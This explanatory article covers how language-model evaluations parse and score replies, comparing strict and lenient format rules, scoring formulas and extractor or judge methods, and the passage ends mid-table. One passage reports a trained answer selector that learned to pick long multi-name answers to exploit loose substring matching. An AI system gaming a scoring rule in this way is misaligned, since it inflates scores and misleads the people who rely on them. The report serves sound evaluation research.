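# Output-format faithfulness in language model evaluations

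## How an evaluation turns a model's reply into a score

Output-format faithfulness is the degree to which a language model's replies keep to the form that the prompt asks for, such as a table, working code or a single digit. It matters in evaluations, the tests researchers use to measure what a model can do, because a program usually reads the replies and one stray word can make it misread them. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe the common method of putting hundreds of questions to a model and scoring the answers automatically. They write that automating the scoring is easy with multiple-choice questions, which is true as long as the model replies with only a letter.

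The phrase "format faithfulness" comes from *REFF*, a December 2024 paper by Yao, Huang and colleagues. For each task in their benchmark, FormatBench, they wrote a format checker, a program that takes a question and a reply and returns 1 if the reply fits the required format and −1 if it does not. The program checks only the format, so a wrong answer in the right format passes. AI researchers also use "faithfulness" to mean that the reasoning a model writes out accurately describes how it reached its answer. Format faithfulness does not measure this, and a model could invent all of its reasoning and still follow the format perfectly.

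### From prompt to verdict

A prompt might contain the question "Is 97 a prime number?" and the instruction to answer only 0 or 1, where 1 means yes. Since 97 is prime, the correct reply is "1". This is a bare answer, meaning that it contains only the requested label.

The instruction and the question together make up the prompt, the text that the model receives. An evaluator can put the instruction next to the question or in the system prompt, which *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) describes as the standing layer of instructions that a deployed model receives before any user writes to it. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and a question but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt places a few solved examples, or "shots", before the question (15, answer 0; 13, answer 1). Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) defined both settings in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced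 GPT-3. They conceded that zero-shot prompting is sometimes "unfairly hard", because even a person may not see what format the questioner wants without an example. The examples are more text for the model to continue from and do not change the model itself.

The model then writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages roughly three quarters of an English word according to *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026). At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, as Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains. The software picks one token, often the most probable, adds it to the text and feeds the extended text back into the model. The software isn't restricted to picking "0" or "1", so the reply can begin with "The" if that is the most probable first token.

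An evaluator can also use likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the allowed answers. The model writes no reply, so it can't break the format. Brown and colleagues used this method for two-way classification and replaced labels such as 0 and 1 with more meaningful words such as "True" and "False".

When the model does write, it continues until it produces a stop token or reaches the evaluator's length limit, which can be very short. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) asked models to sort news articles, told them to "Respond with only the category name" and allowed 20 tokens. *Linguistic Intelligence in Large Language Models for Telecommunications* (2024) allowed three. Of its four models, Llama-2 and Zephyr produced only the label, but Falcon and Mistral sometimes used all three tokens on openings such as "Based on the", so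 nobody can tell which label would have followed.

A model's training partly determines how likely it is to give a bare answer. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text, so it may follow an exam question with another exam question. An instruction-tuned model has had further training in following requests. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) gave early evidence that this training helps when prompts contain no examples. Its instruction-tuned model beat GPT-3's zero-shot results on 20 of 25 datasets.

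A reasoning model has been trained further, typically with reinforcement learning that rewards correct results, to write out its working before it answers. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that fixing the first two tokens of a base model's response could bring its reasoning performance close to that of its reinforcement-trained counterpart. An instruction that the first token must be the answer may therefore affect how well a model reasons.

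The parser is the code that then looks for an answer in the reply. EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture*, part of the manual for its widely used evaluation program, calls this step a "filter". Dwivedi and Soni write the parser as a function φ that turns any string of text into either one of the allowed labels or ⊥, a parse failure. For the question about 97, φ can return 0, 1 or ⊥. The scoring code compares a 0 or a 1 with the answer key. A ⊥ goes to the fallback rule, which may mark the reply wrong, guess, pick the closest option or drop the question. The score therefore measures φ as well as the model, and Dwivedi and Soni's notation reflects this.

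Replies from reasoning models are harder to parse because their working may mention several candidate answers before the last one. The parser in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) scans the marked answers from last to first, so that an early guess cannot replace the final choice.

*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with yes-or-no grammar questions, first uses a parser that trims spaces, puts the reply in lower case and looks for a yes or a no. If that fails, the code sends the reply to a second language model, which only converts it into "yes" or "no" and is not told which model wrote it. Fewer than 2% of responses needed this second step. Fewer than 0.03% of all responses still could not be classified, and those count as incorrect.

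The scoring of a format failure can also depend on which model produced it. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), marks a reply without the expected answer pattern as incorrect and keeps it in the total. If a second model grades the reply and its verdict is unreadable, Inspect excludes the sample from the accuracy figure. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* argues that the grader is part of the measuring instrument, so its failure is not evidence about the model under test.

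### Six replies to one question

Suppose the question about 97 brings in these six replies:

1. "1"
2. "1."
3. "The answer is 1"
4. "Yes"
5. "A prime has no divisors other than 1 and itself, and odd numbers can be deceptive, so 97 deserves a careful check."
6. "To test 97, try each prime below 10. It does not divide by 2 or by 3, and" (here the length limit cuts in)

Three parsers can read the replies. The exact parser accepts a reply only if the whole reply is "1". The ordered parser follows *INCLUDE-2.0*, a multilingual exam benchmark by Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), who first gave credit only for a letter inside a prescribed answer tag. After looking at what models wrote, they added fallbacks for a bare letter, a leading letter followed by punctuation, and an explicit "Answer is" phrase, tried in that order. Anything else scores zero. The table uses digits in place of their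 letters. The loosest parser accepts any reply that contains "1", as the `includes()` function does in UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*.

| Reply | Compliant? | Gives the right answer? | Exact parser | Ordered parser | "1" anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "1" | yes | yes | correct | correct | correct |
| 2. "1." | no | yes | wrong | correct | correct |
| 3. "The answer is 1" | no | yes | wrong | correct | correct |
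| 4. "Yes" | no | yes | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 5. Never commits | no | no | wrong | wrong | correct |
| 6. Cut off | no | no | wrong | wrong | correct |
| **Total** | **1** | **4** | **1** | **3** | **5** |

Four replies give the right answer, but none of the parsers marks exactly four correct. All of them miss "Yes" because it contains no digit, though any human reader would understand it. A second model of the kind M-GATE uses would probably catch it. The loosest parser marks the fifth reply correct because of a "1" in the definition of a prime, and the sixth because of the "1" in "10". The parser in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reads whole numbers to avoid confusing "10" with "1". It would score the sixth reply correctly but not the fifth, where the 1 stands alone.

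The full stop in the second reply breaks the format if the instruction is taken literally, but the `exact_match` function in NVIDIA's evaluation software strips punctuation before it compares, so "1." would pass there. Some researchers accept small variations on purpose. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) takes its main results from a parser that tolerates small differences in the answer marker, because a strict parser may reject otherwise clear answers. It uses the strict parser for a sensitivity check.

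A strict parser measures compliance only if it checks for the format the prompt requested. One example in EleutherAI's *Scoring and Metrics* has a "strict-match" rule that looks for the words "The answer is" followed by a number. The third reply would pass under that rule, and the bare "1" would fail.

### Four measures

Let an evaluation ask N questions and get one reply to each. K of the replies keep to the format, and R of those K are also right. A further W replies are right but in the wrong form. Four measures follow:

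- Compliance rate: F = K / N
- Strict accuracy: S = R / N
- Content accuracy: C = (R + W) / N
- Accuracy among compliant replies: A = R / K

If at least one reply is compliant, **S = F × A**, because F × A = (K / N) × (R / K) = R / N, which is S.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, and 160 of its replies keep to the format. Of those 160, 120 are right, and 25 of the other 40 contain the right answer. Then F is 80%, A is 75% and S is 60%, which is 0.80 × 0.75. C is 145 out of 200, or 72.5%. The same model on the same questions has three different accuracies, A, S and C, and a paper might report any of them as "accuracy". The spread is wider for the six replies about 97, where S is one in six, C is four in six, and A is 100%, based on a single reply.

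In the example, F × C is 58%, which differs from S because compliant replies are right more often than the rest. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) defines "output accuracy" as task accuracy times valid structure, which can lead readers to multiply the two percentages. The correct calculation multiplies the two values for each reply, each 0 or 1, and then averages the products.

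Their results also include nearly the largest possible gap between C and S. They asked GPT-4o to answer school arithmetic problems in JSON, a text format with named fields. It got 95.7% of them right, but it wrapped its JSON in the marks that display text as code, so their checker rejected every reply. F and S were both zero, and A was undefined because it was zero divided by zero.

C is the hardest of the four to measure, since it needs a reader that can find the answer in any wording. *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) estimates C as S divided by F, which equals A by the identity above. A covers only the compliant replies. If B is the share of non-compliant replies that contain the right answer, then C = F × A + (1 − F) × B, so A − C = (1 − F) × (A − B). In the example, B is 62.5% and A overestimates C by 2.5 percentage points. The error shrinks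 as F approaches 100%, and it is zero if the model is equally accurate whether or not it keeps to the format.

Do and colleagues set a minimum compliance rate below which they regard the estimate as unreliable. But their threshold has the form of the standard sample-size formula for a finite population, which treats the compliant replies as a random draw from all replies. There is little reason to expect this, since a model may well stray from the required format most often on the questions that are hardest for it. Dwivedi and Soni warn that, for their own version of A, parse failures may be more common in some categories than in others.

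When few replies comply with the format, A can become nearly meaningless. In *CrowdCue* (2026), where the task is to count the people in a photograph, an instruction-tuned model without task-specific training gave a readable count for only 179 of 1,332 images (13.4%). Typically it wrote long descriptions, mixed the count into conversational text or declined to commit to a number. The paper computes the average error on the 179 images but marks it as not comparable with its other results. *When Synthetic Users Fail* reports accuracy twice, once without the invalid replies and once with each of them counted as a failure. However, it treats a non-compliant reply as valid if the parser can recover the answer from the surrounding prose, so a published validity rate can be well above F.

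In the 200-question example, S and C differ only because of 25 replies that were correct but non-compliant. These replies get no credit under S and full credit under C, while A excludes them along with the 15 non-compliant replies that were wrong. Choosing among the three scores requires deciding how much credit a correct answer in the wrong format should get, and evaluators disagree about that.

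## The view that a badly formatted answer is a wrong answer

Evaluators who score strictly report S, which gives no credit to a right answer in the wrong format. They do so mainly because, outside evaluations too, a program is often the first thing to process a model's reply.

An answer in the wrong format can be unusable even if its content is correct. For example, a program that stores a 0 or a 1 for each question can't store "The answer is 1". Xia, Xing and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *FoFo* about AI agents, which carry out tasks such as organising medical records. They wrote that "precise adherence to specified formats given by humans is essential" for such work. Their benchmark has 494 instructions, and a reply fails if it misses a single formatting requirement. One instruction asks for a prescription with the medicines in a table and the lifestyle advice in bullet points,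 so a reply with the right medicines would still fail if it didn't put them in a table.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), on infrastructure for testing agents, lists typical mismatches: "4.0" where the checker requires "4", "zero" instead of "0", prose around what should be a bare value, or a field name in a different spelling style. A person would hardly notice most of these, but code that looks up a field by its exact name won't find it if the name is spelled differently.

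A developer could make the receiving program less strict, for example by having it remove the marks that display text as code. Those marks are why GPT-4o scored zero in the test by Galeone and colleagues. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) measured how much removing them would help. Nine models had to return data that met a fixed specification, and 681 replies failed because they were wrapped in these marks. With the marks removed, 327 of them passed. The other 354 had a further fault, nearly always a text that exceeded a length limit. Of the wrapped replies, 350 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 640 had a further fault, compared with 4 of Claude Sonnet 5's 41. Bad wrapping was therefore a much better sign of faulty contents for Haiku than for Sonnet.

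### Following the instruction as part of the task

Another argument for strictness, besides those about software, is that a model that ignores the requested format has failed to do something the evaluator asked for. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) gives this reason in its account of BenchHub, which combines 54 existing benchmarks in ten languages. In its main tests, 15 models were given questions in English and Korean and told to put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box. Replies were marked wrong if the parser could not extract an answer, because such failures "partly reflect a model's instruction following ability in the evaluated language".

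The evidence for this came from Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. Extraction failed on 97.99% of its Korean replies but only 13.33% of its English ones, although the instruction was the same in both languages.

BenchHub's developers also compare how models rank in Korean and in English, and a weak Korean parser could have produced the differences they found. To check, they improved the rules for finding unboxed answers in Korean, such as the equivalent of "the correct answer is B", and rescored every reply. The failure rate fell below 15% for every model. The new rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the old ones, where 1 means an identical order. They also read 160 of the remaining failures and found a valid answer in only two. They concluded that extraction problems were unlikely to be the main cause of the Korean–English differences.

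That conclusion looks sound for the rankings as a whole, but less so for Gemma, whose corrected position accounts for most of the small remaining change. The paper's figures for Gemma also conflict. One table lists its remaining Korean failures as 1.14%, while another shows no extractable answer in 43.40% of its Korean replies. On either figure, the new rules recovered an answer from more than half of Gemma's Korean replies, so its original Korean score mostly reflected a missing box.

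### An exact rule leaves nothing to guess

Exact matching takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. A language model that extracts answers from prose may give different results for the same reply. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) used a model to shorten long replies. On a set of 376 questions, it returned a different string for one reply when they called it again, and the system's score was 1.3 in one run and 1.6 in the other. Exact matching would have avoided this tiny difference.

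Exact rules also spare the evaluator from interpreting unclear replies. In *LeanReviewBench* (2026), models review projects written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and reply "aligned" or "misaligned". The parser ignores capitalisation and surrounding spaces but accepts nothing else around the label. The paper states that labels "are neither inferred from explanations nor recovered by repairing malformed responses". A looser rule would be risky, since a search for "aligned" would also match "misaligned". The benchmark penalises formatting failures in accuracy, where they stay in the total, but not in precision and recall, which exclude them.

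Pham and Tran ran into a more serious problem with loose matching. Their system answers questions when a retrieved text and the model's own knowledge may disagree. It collects several candidate answers, and a small trained selector picks one or abstains. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

Their first matching rule, which they also used to label the selector's training data, counted an answer as right if the correct name appeared anywhere in it. The selector learned to pick long, sentence-like answers that listed several names, any of which could match. Under a strict rule, the system's score with a Qwen model fell from 48.9 to 19.2, while the scores of competing methods changed by only a few points. Of the system's answers that the first rule counted as right, 435 were longer than six words, compared with 32 for a simple baseline that calls the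 model once.

This is strong evidence against substring matching, especially where a system trains on the result, but weaker evidence for penalising bad form. The repaired procedure sends any answer longer than four words to the extractor, which cannot see the answer key, before applying the strict match, so a wordy reply with one clear answer can still get full credit. Pham and Tran later retrained the selector on lenient labels and left the rest of the repaired system unchanged. The score did not change with Qwen and fell by 1.4 points with Llama, so lenient labels did little damage once the other repairs were in place.

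### Degrees of strictness

"Strict" can mean several different rules. The table lists them for a prompt that asks for exactly one of the labels TRUE, FALSE or UNCERTAIN. Each rule after the first accepts everything the rule above it accepts, and more.

| Rule | What it newly accepts | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string | "UNCERTAIN" | Rejects a reply with an invisible space at the end |
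| Ignore outer spaces and case | " uncertain" | Merges labels that differ only in case |
| Ignore outer punctuation | "Uncertain." | Can turn "-1" into "1" in a task with numbers |
| Leading label, then explanation | "UNCERTAIN. The speaker is only guessing." | Reads "UNCERTAIN at first sight, but in fact TRUE" as UNCERTAIN |

*LeanReviewBench* follows the second rule, and the NVIDIA function described earlier strips punctuation, as the third does.

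Some rules don't fit on this scale. *WMIP* (2026), a test of how well models keep track of changing quantities, allows any amount of prose but requires exactly one whole number in the reply. For the question about 97, that rule would accept "The answer is 1". It would reject the reply that never settles on an answer, the reply that the length limit cuts off, and "97 is prime, so the answer is 1", because each contains more than one number. The letter rule in *When Synthetic Users Fail* takes the first standalone capital that is a valid option, so it would record "A close reading favours C" as A.

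Strictness can differ even within one benchmark. *MathlibPR* (2026), which tests predictions about whether proposed changes to a mathematics library were accepted, counts invalid replies as errors. For the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, it uses a stricter validator that neither removes code marks nor requests a repair. This validator rejected a Claude Code reply that was almost complete JSON with a single syntax error near the end. Error rates from the two validators are not directly comparable.

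### A thousand replies under two rules

The choice between the top and bottom rows of the table can change a result completely. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, studied whether training a model towards a personality type affects its judgements. In one task, they asked for a single label on each of 1,009 passages from CommitmentBank, a dataset about whether a speaker is committed to the truth of a claim.

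Liu and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction-tuned model from Meta. Base is the unmodified model, and the other two, Thinking and Feeling, are named after Myers-Briggs personality types. The researchers trained these two on 12,159 pairs of responses, each with one logical response and one guided by personal values. They trained Thinking to prefer the logical responses and Feeling to prefer the value-guided ones. All three versions received the same task prompt, with no instruction about personality, so they differ only in their training.

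| Version | Replies with only a label | Replies read as UNCERTAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 580 (57.5%) | 78.9% |
| Thinking | 819 (81.2%) | 49.0% |
| Feeling | 77 (7.6%) | 96.1% |

The last column uses the paper's parser, which accepts a leading label followed by an explanation. Under this parser, the Feeling version answered UNCERTAIN on 970 of the 1,009 passages. A parser that required an exact match would discard 932 of its replies, although all of them begin with a clear "UNCERTAIN". Only 77 replies would remain, so its accuracy on the 858 passages that have a reference answer would fall from 16.8% to at most 9.0%.

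The strict count is useful here even to someone who would never score by it, because it shows that the training changed the form of the replies as much as their content. All 932 longer replies began with UNCERTAIN, so only 38 of the 77 bare answers, about half, can have been UNCERTAIN. On the 75 passages where all three versions gave a bare answer, the UNCERTAIN counts were 36 for Base, 27 for Thinking and 37 for Feeling, so the large gap between Base and Feeling almost disappears. Liu and colleagues caution that this does not show that formatting caused the gap. Those 75 passages may be the ones that gave the Feeling version least reason to hedge, and a model that hedges more may also add more explanation.

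### One number for two abilities

The main objection to strict scoring is that the strict score S mixes what a model knows with how well it follows a formatting convention. The two can differ widely. Xia and colleagues list Mistral 7B Instruct at 92.8 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests, and Gemini Pro at 79.7. On their own format benchmark, Mistral scores 46.9 and Gemini 80.3. A developer cannot tell from a low strict score alone whether to teach the model facts or formatting. *The Format Tax* (2026) uses looser extraction when its first parser fails, because it aims to measure reasoning "independent of format compliance".

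Strict parsing can also make an evaluator's own mistakes look like findings. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested whether a wrong hint would mislead a model. The strict parser marked 154 of 400 replies correct without the hint and none of 400 with it, an apparent loss of 38.5 percentage points. Every reply marked wrong contained the right answer, followed by a source marker. The prompt had asked for this marker, but the parser treated it as part of the answer. When the researchers removed the marker, all 800 replies were correct, so the hint had changed only how often the model added it.

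These replies had followed the prompt, so the fault was in the parser, which checked for a different format. A defender of strict scoring can fairly say that a badly formatted answer should still count as wrong. In practice, though, an exact rule fails replies that followed the prompt when the parser expects something else, and the paper recommends reading a sample of the replies that the scorer marks as failures.

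Defenders have a better reply to the main objection: users also depend on both knowledge and formatting. A clinic gets no benefit from medical knowledge that its software can't read, so S reflects the model's usefulness to that clinic better than any measure of knowledge alone. This argument is convincing when the evaluator's parser resembles the user's software, but it doesn't apply to someone who reads the model's answers in a chat window and can easily understand "The answer is 1".

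Developers usually correct a model's formatting. When Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, needed single letters from Claude 3 and got full sentences, they added the instruction "Answer with only a single letter" for that model. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest on linguistics problems, scored answers by their position, so one missing line could lose a model credit for a whole series of correct answers. Light parsing of the raw replies raised Claude Opus to 75.1 from 61.0, the score a user would get without doing any work on the format. The parsing barely changed the scores of the contest entries, because their teams had already dealt with the format. The three winning teams had asked for answers only and put work into their parsers.

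## The view that the answer should count however it is worded

Evaluators who reject strict scoring want to report C, the share of questions a model answers correctly in any wording. They argue that a test of arithmetic should measure arithmetic. A model that writes "$21" where the answer key has "21" has done the sum correctly, and marking it wrong lowers the score for a reason unrelated to arithmetic.

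Small models benefit most from this view. According to Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), they often fail evaluations because they struggle to produce the expected format, so parsers miss some of their answers. Liquid AI, which develops models for phones and laptops, therefore wrote its own evaluation program, with a parser that accounts for how LFM2 and four competing model families tend to format their answers.

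Strict scores can also change when the ability being tested hardly does. In *zip2zip++*, Geng, Gentilini and colleagues (2026) trained models to read and write compressed text and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Two training runs that differed only in random seed scored 67.8% and 66.0% under a lenient parser, a difference small enough to be chance. Under a strict parser, the second run scored 4.1 points higher than the first. The seed apparently affected how often the model used the required format more than how well it calculated.

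In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), human annotators judged whether models' answers were correct under 12 prompt templates, and their verdicts mostly stayed the same across templates. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was above 0.6. Some of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording may therefore come from evaluators' parsers, although agreement at this level is also consistent with some real changes in the answers.

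### Searching for phrases and last numbers

The simplest lenient method is an ordered list of text patterns, such as the one INCLUDE-2.0 uses. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote a broad set of such patterns for multiple-choice questions. These patterns match "answer is B", "answer should be B" and "B is correct", with or without bold type. If several phrases match, the code keeps the last one.

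The last-number rule takes the final number in the reply as the answer, regardless of the phrases around it, on the assumption that a model states its conclusion at the end. For multiple-choice questions, the equivalent rule takes the last capital letter that stands alone.

On the six replies about whether 97 is prime, the last-number rule marks "1", "1." and "The answer is 1" correct. It rejects the reply that never commits to an answer, whose last number is 97, and the one cut off by the length limit, whose last number is 3. It wrongly rejects "Yes", which contains no number. The result is good but partly lucky. If the reply that never commits had ended with "so it deserves a careful check", its last number would have been the 1 in the definition of a prime, and the rule would have marked it correct.

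### GSM8K's two standard filters

The worked solutions in GSM8K end with four hash marks and the answer, such as "#### 18". EleutherAI's evaluation program has two filters for this benchmark. The strict-match filter looks for the four hash marks followed directly by a number, while flexible-extract takes the last number in the response.

*vSkipper* (Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki, 2026) used both flexible-extract and strict-match to measure the accuracy of a modified Llama-3-8B that skips an average of 8 of its 32 layers to reduce computation. Compared with the original model, accuracy on the 1,319 test problems fell by 5.5 percentage points under flexible-extract but rose by 5.3 under strict-match.

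The filters disagreed because the two models wrote differently. The original model often left out the hash marks or put something other than a number after them, so strict-match could not use 271 of its replies (20.5%), compared with 121 (9.2%) for the modified model. The modified model tended to add a line about its confidence after the answer, which the original model never did. In 38 of the modified model's replies (2.9%), flexible-extract extracted the confidence figure instead of the answer.

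Da and colleagues settled on a combined rule, which uses strict-match when strict-match finds a number and flexible-extract otherwise. The table shows what each rule extracts from five endings. The first two endings come from *vSkipper*, and the other three are illustrative.

| End of the reply | Model's answer | strict-match | flexible-extract | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "#### 594", then "Confidence: 95%" | 594 | 594 | 95 | 594 |
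| "#### $21" | 21 | nothing | 21 | 21 |
| "She pays 18 dollars." | 18 | nothing | 18 | 18 |
| "#### 18", then a new problem that ends in 40 | 18 | 18 | 40 | 18 |
| "She pays 18 dollars. Confidence: 95%" | 18 | nothing | 95 | 95 |

The modified model lost 3.3 points under the combined rule. This is probably close to the true loss, since Da and colleagues found few replies that strict-match misread and flexible-extract read correctly (at most 0.61% in any run). The original model scores the same under the combined rule as under flexible-extract, so the 2.3-point difference between the two rules' estimates of the loss comes entirely from the modified model. It amounts to about 30 correct answers that flexible-extract missed because it extracted the confidence figure instead.

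The paper is mainly about new software that runs such models faster, but it also covers whether the software adds errors of its own. The choice of filter made little difference to that result. With all three filters, the added loss or gain was less than half a point, with zero inside the margin of error. The modified model wrote its confidence line about equally often with and without the new software (3.0% and 2.9% of replies), so the misreadings cancelled out. The risk from extraction errors is greatest when comparing models that write differently.

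Geng and colleagues found large errors in both directions within one family of models. Their uncompressed version of Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 0.37 under strict-match and 0.75 under a lenient rule. Many of its replies had the right number but no marker. The version trained with their new compression method scored 0.22 and 0.68, so compression appeared to lower the score by 15 points under the strict rule and 7 under the lenient one.

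With the larger Phi-3-medium, the last-number rule failed instead. In 275 of 1,319 replies, the uncompressed version of this model answered correctly and then wrote an unrelated new problem, so the last number belonged to the new problem. The model scored 0.49 under the last-number rule, 0.66 under strict-match, and 0.70 under a combined rule almost identical to that in *vSkipper*. The 275 replies account for essentially all of the rise from 0.49 to 0.70. No other model's score moved by more than half a point when Geng and colleagues switched from the last-number rule to the combined one. An evaluator who had checked the last-number rule only on the smaller model would have found nothing wrong with it.

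Strict scores can mislead developers about which of their changes helped. When Geng and colleagues changed how their model numbers positions in compressed text, its strict score more than tripled, from 0.066 to 0.210, but its score under the combined rule rose only from 0.623 to 0.650. They treat the difference between the two scores as a formatting effect but don't dismiss it, because the compressed models also did worse on a separate test of following instructions.

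Even a replicated result can depend on the filter. In *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of compressing the memory that a model keeps of earlier text. Under strict-match, one method scored 3.3 points below the other on 1,119 test problems. They then registered a prediction in advance and confirmed it on 1,119 other problems, where the gap was 2.5 points. When they rescored the saved replies with flexible-extract, the gaps shrank to 0.2 points and zero. Preregistration did not prevent this problem, presumably because the difference in formatting also replicated.

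Under the lenient rule, the weaker method still scored 5.3 points below uncompressed memory on the test problems, so the rule had not hidden every difference. Lu and colleagues caution that the two methods may still differ, since the margins of error are about two points either way, and that neither filter tests whether the reasoning was sound.

### Finding a letter in long reasoning

The extraction method can affect results even on multiple-choice questions, which look easier to score than arithmetic because the possible answers are known in advance. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) examined this effect in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* and concluded that inconsistencies in current practice can lead researchers to misjudge models.

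The problem is worse with reasoning models. Jo and colleagues tested five of them on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, using five rules for extracting answers and marking a reply wrong if the rule found no answer. The smallest of three Qwen3 models came first under the narrowest rule, but the middle one came first under the rule that accepted a broad set of phrases. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more options, the largest, Qwen3-32B, scored 15.3% under the narrowest rule and 68.4% under the broad one.

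One of Qwen3-32B's replies, for example, ended with a boxed answer that gave the text of an option instead of its letter. The narrowest rule found nothing, and the broad set of phrases picked up an answer from the middle of the reasoning. The last-capital rule returned "C", which was a unit of measurement in the option's text. Questions about which statement is *not* correct cause a similar problem. The reasoning usually identifies several correct statements before the final answer, and a parser that searches for "is correct" may pick one of them.

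### Asking the model to restate its answer

Jo and colleagues proposed a method that they call answer regeneration, which avoids searching through the reasoning:

1. The model reasons and replies as usual.
2. The evaluation program sends the original question and the whole reply back to the model, followed by the word "Answer:". The model's reasoning mode is now off.
3. For a multiple-choice question, the program compares the probabilities of the option letters, which is likelihood scoring. For other questions, the model writes a short answer and a simple parser reads it.

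The table compares this method with whichever extraction rule gave each model its highest score. R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen3-8B are smaller models that learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1 models.

| Model | MMLU, best rule | MMLU, restated | GSM8K, best rule | GSM8K, restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1 | 87.1 | 93.5 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.8 | 85.0 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1 | 83.3 | 91.9 | 91.1 |
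| R1-Llama-8B | 64.8 | 68.8 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 77.6 | 80.7 | 85.8 | 91.1 |

Restating gave the higher score in nine of the ten comparisons. Its advantage over EleutherAI's standard filters was far larger. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B scored 3.3% under strict-match and 33.3% under flexible-extract, although it could solve about 95% of the problems.

A higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, so Jo and colleagues also compared the methods with human readings. They labelled by hand the answer each reply reached in 300 cases where restating and the extraction rule disagreed. Restating matched the human label much more often. A similar check on GSM8K was less reassuring. Where the two methods disagreed, restating was correct in 16.3% of cases and the rule in 6.1%, so neither was correct in more than three quarters of them.

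They also point out that restating ranks the Qwen3 models by size, which they take as a sign that it reflects real ability. This is weak support because it assumes what the test was meant to establish.

More seriously, the second call can produce an answer the first reply never gave. Suppose a program sends back the reply about 97 that stops at "It does not divide by 2 or by 3, and". The model will probably choose 1, and the evaluation will record a correct answer to a question the model had not finished answering. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of the MMLU replies in the study were unfinished in this way. Jo and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method can still select an answer from these replies.

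Random guessing could explain part of R1-Qwen3-8B's improvement. The best rule found no answer in 55.3% of the model's unfinished replies, or about 3.8% of all its replies. On four-option questions, a random letter would be right a quarter of the time, so guessing in those cases would add nearly one point to the score, out of a total gain of 3.1 points.

Jo and colleagues also tried using a different model for the second call. When Gemma-3-1B, a very small model, restated the answers in Qwen3-32B's replies, the score was 86.9, compared with 87.1 when Qwen3-32B did it. This suggests that most of the answers were already in the replies. But R1-Llama-8B's score was 68.8 when it restated its own answers and 72.5 when Qwen3-8B did. Qwen3-8B knows more, and some of the extra 3.7 points may come from its own answers. Jo and colleagues recommend using the same model for both steps. This keeps another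 model's answers out of the score, but the tested model can still answer for the first time in the second step.

### A second model as extractor or judge

An evaluator can also give the reply to a second model. An extractor is given the reply and returns only the answer it finds, as in M-GATE. A judge is also given the reference answer and decides whether the reply agrees with it. A judge can recognise that "Yes" means 1 or that "half" means 0.5 without a separate rule for each. However, a judge that has the reference answer may too readily read it into a vague reply, which is why Pham and Tran did not give it to their extractor.

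Some benchmarks combine the two steps. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark with questions about images, first extracts the final answer and puts it in a standard form. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checks whether it matches the reference. On 600 replies, 100 from each of six model runs, Gemini's agreement with human annotators ranged from 0.88 to 0.98. This agreement tended to be lower where the humans agreed less with each other.

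*Eliminating Discriminative Shortcuts in Multiple Choice Evaluations with Answer Matching* proposes replacing multiple choice altogether with a judge. The model under test receives the question without the options and answers in its own words, and another model compares the reply with the reference answer. The main reason for the change is that models can score highly on popular multiple-choice benchmarks from the options alone, without seeing the question. Removing the options removes that shortcut and the need to extract a letter from the reply. The method's developers report that small open models can do the matching well enough and that the method costs less than a multiple-choice evaluation.

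However, answer matching changes the test, because a model that can recognise the right answer among four options may be unable to produce it. The resulting score therefore measures a harder task and is not a corrected multiple-choice score.

The judge's reliability depends on the model and the material. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from different cultures, reports that model judges agreed with two humans on which answers were right about as closely as the two humans agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters, was 0.80 between the humans and 0.79 to 0.81 between the model judges and the humans.

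High agreement can still hide a large error in the score. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. Each figure is a percentage of all answers:

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 |

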